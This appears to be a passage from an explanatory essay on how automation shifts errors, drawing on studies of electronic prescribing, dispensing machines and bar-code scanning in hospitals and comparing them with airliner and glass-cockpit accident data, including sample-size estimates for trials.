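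The kinds of error also changed. After a year, wrong-route and wrong-frequency errors had each fallen by more than half, but duplicate orders for the same treatment were 48 percent more common than on paper. In interviews during the first weeks, staff often said they were inexperienced with the software and had trouble using it alongside the remaining paper charts. By six months, they were more likely to say it improved safety, but they also worried about selecting the wrong item from a menu.

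Actual harm was too rare for a firm conclusion. Specialists linked errors to harm in 21 patients, 11 while the wards used paper and 10 in the first 70 days with the software. They were certain of the link in four cases. Most of the harmed patients had received a wrong dose, and wrong doses were still the most common error a year later.

The trial also provides a rare estimate of how many prescribing errors other staff notice. According to the records, staff detected 9 percent of errors with paper prescribing and 17 percent a year after the switch to electronic prescribing. At those rates, undetected errors fell from about 13.2 to 9.7 per 100 orders, an unadjusted drop of 26 percent. This does not fit a simple account in which electronic prescribing makes everyone less watchful. However, software may record corrections more clearly than paper does, in which case detection improved less than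 it seems.

Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, used data from the same hospital and added a sample from four years after the change. They examined 1,315 errors that could have caused at least moderate harm and judged whether the software had contributed to each. Their counts give these rates per 100 orders:

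| Potentially harmful errors | First 70 days | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-related | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

At four years, the total was about 30 percent lower than the 3.7 on paper. The whole fall after the first year was in errors unrelated to the software. Software-related errors rose again over that period and by four years were not significantly less common than in the first 70 days, so users did not simply learn to avoid them. They often arose from new ways of working, for example when a doctor who had not refreshed the screen missed a recent change to a patient's drugs.

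Errors that could have caused permanent harm or death fell from about 0.56 per 100 orders on paper to 0.26 four years after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing. Software contributed to 22 of the 28 such errors found at four years. The comparison has no control wards and spans the start of the pandemic, so it does not show that electronic prescribing caused the whole fall.

The hospital could still have prevented more of these software-related errors. Five years after the system was introduced, Raban and colleagues entered the errors into a test version and found features that might prevent only 33 percent of them. They also cite a review of 14 studies in which a median of 26 percent of prescribing errors in hospitals with order entry were software-related.

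Involving pharmacists in prescribing can also reduce the errors that remain after software is introduced. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* examined a service in which pharmacists helped prepare drug orders for children admitted through the emergency department. The service prevented about one error for every two patients, even though staff already prescribed electronically. Having a pharmacist help with the order was more effective than having one give doctors an accurate drug history. The study was retrospective and not randomized, but it suggests that hospitals should compare new software with extra staff as well as with paper.

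### Why deaths are a poor measure

Two well-known studies of order entry reported opposite changes in mortality. Han and colleagues reported in 2005 that mortality rose after a children's hospital introduced order entry. Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that hospital-wide mortality fell after a hospital introduced a commercial system.

Deaths matter more than wrong orders, but medication errors cause only a small share of hospital deaths. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions and 100 deaths a year, 4 of them caused by medication errors. If order-entry software prevented half of those 4 deaths, it would save two lives a year. But the annual total commonly rises or falls by 10 through chance, so a before-and-after comparison could easily show more deaths even though the software was working.

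A much larger change in deaths would be hard to attribute to prescribing errors alone, since it might come from sicker patients, new staff or faster treatment. Order entry can also affect deaths by changing how quickly a critically ill patient gets a drug, which a count of wrong doses would not measure.

Differences in timing may also account for some of the disagreement between studies. In Westbrook and colleagues' trial, potentially harmful errors rose in the first 70 days and returned to their old level within a year. A mortality study that covered only the first few months of a new system could therefore find harm where a longer one found a benefit. The difference in timing would not show that either result was correct.

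### What machines for dispensing can prevent

The amount of harm a machine can prevent is limited by how much occurs at the step it automates. In the 1995 figures that Yusuff and colleagues cite, dispensing accounts for 4 percent of preventable drug injuries, compared with 34 percent for administration and 56 percent for prescribing. If that split still holds, a pharmacy robot that affected only dispensing could prevent at most 4 percent of these injuries.

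Bedside scanning could prevent as many injuries as eliminating all dispensing injuries would if it prevented 12 percent of administration injuries, and order entry could do the same by preventing 7 percent of prescribing injuries. Because dispensing accounts for a small share of injuries, a modest increase at another stage could also cancel the benefit of automating it. If a new dispensing machine eliminated every dispensing injury but increased administration injuries by 12 percent, perhaps because nurses stopped reading labels, the hospital would have as many injuries as before.

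Poon and colleagues studied bar-code scanning in the pharmacy in 2006 and at the bedside in 2010. In the 1995 breakdown, the bedside accounted for more than eight times as much preventable harm as the pharmacy. Yusuff and colleagues cite the bedside study among those reporting that automation reduces errors and harm. The research on workarounds showed that this benefit depends on whether nurses scan the wristband the patient is wearing or a spare one.

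Dispensing machines can also affect what happens on the ward, so the 4 percent ceiling does not apply to every machine. For example, a cabinet that makes it easier for a nurse to select the right drug can prevent errors in the larger administration category. Several studies have found fewer medication errors with automated dispensing, including Chapuis and colleagues (2010) in an intensive care unit and Cousein and colleagues (2014) in a short-stay ward for older patients. Risør and colleagues (2016, 2018) reported that automated medication systems reduced administration errors in Denmark.

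Yusuff and colleagues also cite a review of automation in outpatient and community settings that found 37 percent fewer medication errors. A pharmacy cannot assume that injuries would fall by the same percentage, because that depends on which errors the machine prevents. Injuries may hardly change if it mainly prevents counting mistakes that staff would have caught anyway, but they might fall by more than 37 percent if it prevents mix-ups between drugs that look alike.

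The ceiling is uncertain because the 1995 figures come from hospitals that mostly worked on paper. Order entry removes much of the copying that causes transcription errors and may reduce prescribing injuries, so the other steps now probably account for a larger share of injuries. A hospital would need its own recent figures before deciding which step to automate next.

### The two fields compared

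| Setting | Outcome measured | Net effect | Errors that moved | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Fatal accidents and hull losses | Large reduction | Some new accidents from confusing or faulty automation | Good counts of accidents, but no controlled comparison |
| Light aircraft with glass cockpits | All accidents and fatal accidents | No clear benefit | Fewer fuel and manoeuvring accidents, more in bad weather and around landing | Weak, because pilots used the aircraft differently and fatal accidents were few |
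| Order entry for adults | Errors and their potential severity | 58 to 66 percent fewer errors, 44 percent fewer serious ones | Fewer unclear orders, more clinical errors involving the software | Moderate, with control wards at one of two hospitals |
| Order entry for children | Errors, potential harm and actual harm | More potential harm at first, 36 percent fewer errors after a year | Fewer wrong routes and frequencies, more duplicate orders | Strong for the first 70 days, weaker afterwards |
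| Dispensing machines and bar-code scanning | Mostly errors | Fewer errors in several studies | Wrong drugs taken by override, and scans that workarounds defeat | Limited for injuries |

Some harm or errors moved elsewhere in every case, but the amount varied. In airliners, the new accidents were few compared with those that disappeared. In hospitals, new errors offset a large part of the gain from order entry, particularly in its first months. The glass-cockpit studies suggest that technology similar to an airliner's may bring little benefit when pilots have less training on it and choose more demanding flights.

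Aviation has better counts of outcomes because nobody can overlook an airliner crash and authorities know how many flights took place. Drug injuries are harder to recognize. Even when Westbrook and colleagues gave specialists the records, the specialists often could not say for certain whether an error had caused the harm.

Medicine has better controlled comparisons, partly because errors are so common. Suppose that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of some event at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the event occurs at a rate r and each occurrence is independent, each of the two groups needs roughly

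n = 47/r

observations. The rates above give very different requirements:

| Event | Rate without the change | Observations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing error | 14.5 per 100 orders | About 320 orders |
| Error linked to actual harm | 1.45 per 1,000 orders | About 32,000 orders |
| Fatal airliner accident | 0.09 per million flights | About 520 million flights |

With 35 million jet flights a year worldwide, the aviation trial would take about 30 years. A real hospital trial would need more orders than the formula gives, because errors cluster by doctor and ward. As the middle row shows, the children's hospital trial could measure errors well but not injuries, because it had fewer than 10,000 orders on paper.

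Hospitals can also introduce software one ward at a time, or even switch it on and off. *A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* describes a 65-week plan to randomize, week by week, whether doctors in Ontario clinics used electronic prescribing. This spreads staff changes and seasonal illness evenly between the two conditions. But doctors who keep returning to paper may never become fluent with the software, and the children's hospital results suggest that its benefits can take months to appear. Such a trial might therefore underestimate the benefits of a year of continuous use.

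Airlines could adapt this method to study common warning signs instead of crashes. Suppose that 3 percent of an airline's landings follow an approach that is too fast or too steep. The airline could install a new alert on its aircraft in random order and, by the same formula, detect a halving of that rate with about 1,600 landings in each group. The trial would show whether crews flew better approaches with the alert, and flight recorder data could reveal any new mistakes, but it would not show whether the alert prevented crashes.
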